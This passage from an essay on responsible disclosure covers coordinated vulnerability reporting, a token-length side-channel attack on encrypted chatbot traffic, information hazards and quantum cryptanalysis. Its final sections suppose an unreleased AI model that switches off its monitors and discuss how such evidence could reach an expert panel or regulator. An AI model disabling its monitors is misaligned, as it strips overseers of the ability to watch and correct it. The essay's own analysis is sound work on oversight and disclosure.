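4. The maker writes a repair, tests it and sends it to users.
5. The finder and the maker publish an account, so that users know to install the repair and other developers can look for the same mistake.

If the maker ignores the report, the finder can publish when the deadline passes. If criminals are already using the flaw, she may have to warn users sooner, because secrecy then mostly protects the criminals.

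Researchers at Ben Gurion University followed roughly this course when they found a way to spy on encrypted conversations with chatbots. Many chatbots send their answers a word or part of a word at a time, and the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of that piece. The researchers said that, under ideal conditions, they could work out the topic of 55 per cent of answers from the lengths alone. They told Cloudflare, a company that runs AI services, and worked with it on a fix that hides the lengths. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* explained the flaw publicly after its customers had the protection.

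The researchers had already fulfilled their duty to Cloudflare's customers when they privately warned Cloudflare, because the company could protect those customers far better than they could protect themselves. Publishing earlier would have revealed the flaw to eavesdroppers while they could still exploit it. But a report that the maker ignores protects nobody, just as Moore's report to the police did not protect Tatiana Tarasoff. The agreed date addresses this problem, because the finder can still warn the public if her private warning fails.

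Anthropic followed the same order with the lattice papers, although there was no flaw to repair and no single maker to tell. The two weeks gave independent experts time to judge the result, so the public got their assessment on the same day as the company's. An Anthropic employee who knew about the result had no remaining duty to announce it herself, because the people best able to judge the danger already knew and nobody was going to lose money or secrets to the attack in the meantime.

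### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term information hazard for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The rumour about broken encryption also did damage, but it was not an information hazard in his sense because it was false. He distinguishes several kinds of hazard, including precise data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and general ideas, which can be hazardous even without the details because people can learn from them what is worth attempting.

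In March 2026, Google found a better quantum attack on elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies. It announced how much computing power the attack would need but kept the method secret. To show that it was telling the truth, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim "without us leaking sensitive attack details" (Google, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, 2026).

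A simple version of such a proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he should believe you, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

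Google's announcement was a useful warning even though it left out the method. Help Net Security reports that Cloudflare followed Google in moving its deadline for post-quantum security to 2029. Rivals and spies learned that a better attack was possible, but they couldn't use one without both the method and a machine that nobody has built.

Full publication of the lattice papers carried even less risk, because the attack is slower than known methods at the sizes people use. It also let every cryptographer look for mistakes and improvements, which matters because confident claims in the field can be wrong. According to the security company Keyfactor, a respected researcher, Daniel Simon, circulated a draft on 31 July describing a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography, and about two weeks later three others proved that his argument could not work.

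No outsider can check the discovery behind the NSA's warning in this way. Naming the algorithm might show attackers where to look, which is a good reason for secrecy if the attack is practical. But the NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so unlike the maker of a web browser, it has an interest in some flaws remaining unfixed. Its public advice to replace vulnerable encryption is evidence that it was not simply keeping this flaw for its own use. An AI company employee who knows the details can reasonably leave the matter with the government for now. She would have reason to reconsider if, after a year, nobody had told the people who maintain the algorithm.

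### When nobody outside can repair the problem

Cryptography is unusually well suited to this kind of warning. Any trained mathematician can check a paper without access to the model that produced it. When a scheme fails, there is usually another to use, and a bank can change its encryption without Anthropic's permission. NIST has already chosen HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. The designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering, withdrew it on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published an attack that Claude had helped to find.

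Suppose instead that an employee has records of an unreleased model switching off its monitors. An outsider can't reproduce this without access to the model. There may be no known repair except to stop using the model, and only the company can do that. Coordinated disclosure ordinarily involves reporting a flaw to a company that didn't know about it, but here the company already knows and may have commercial reasons to keep using the model.

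Safety researchers at rival companies are in some ways the closest equivalent to the cryptographers. They could test their own models for the same behaviour, and one of them might have found a way to prevent it. But an employee who sent them the records would be giving her company's private results to its competitors. It would be safer to send the records to an outside evaluator, though an evaluator has no power over the company. California's attorney general does, but may lack the expertise.

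A panel like the Cryptography Incident Review Group could supply the expertise. Its members would come from several companies and universities and serve in a personal capacity, and they could examine test records without seeing how the model works. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) points out that the cryptographers' group has no obvious formal authority. It needs little, because the users of encryption can act on its advice themselves. A panel on AI control would need a regulator that could demand access to the model and restrict its use. As of December 2026, no American body has both the expertise and those powers.

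The agreed interval would also have to change, because ninety days is usually long enough to repair a browser, but nobody knows how long it takes to make a model controllable, or whether anyone can. A condition would work better than a date. The company could agree not to give the model more access or deploy it more widely until the panel had examined the evidence, and the panel could publish a warning if the company did so anyway. The warning would describe what the model did, how often, on what kind of task and what it had access to, none of which would help a thief or a rival build the model.
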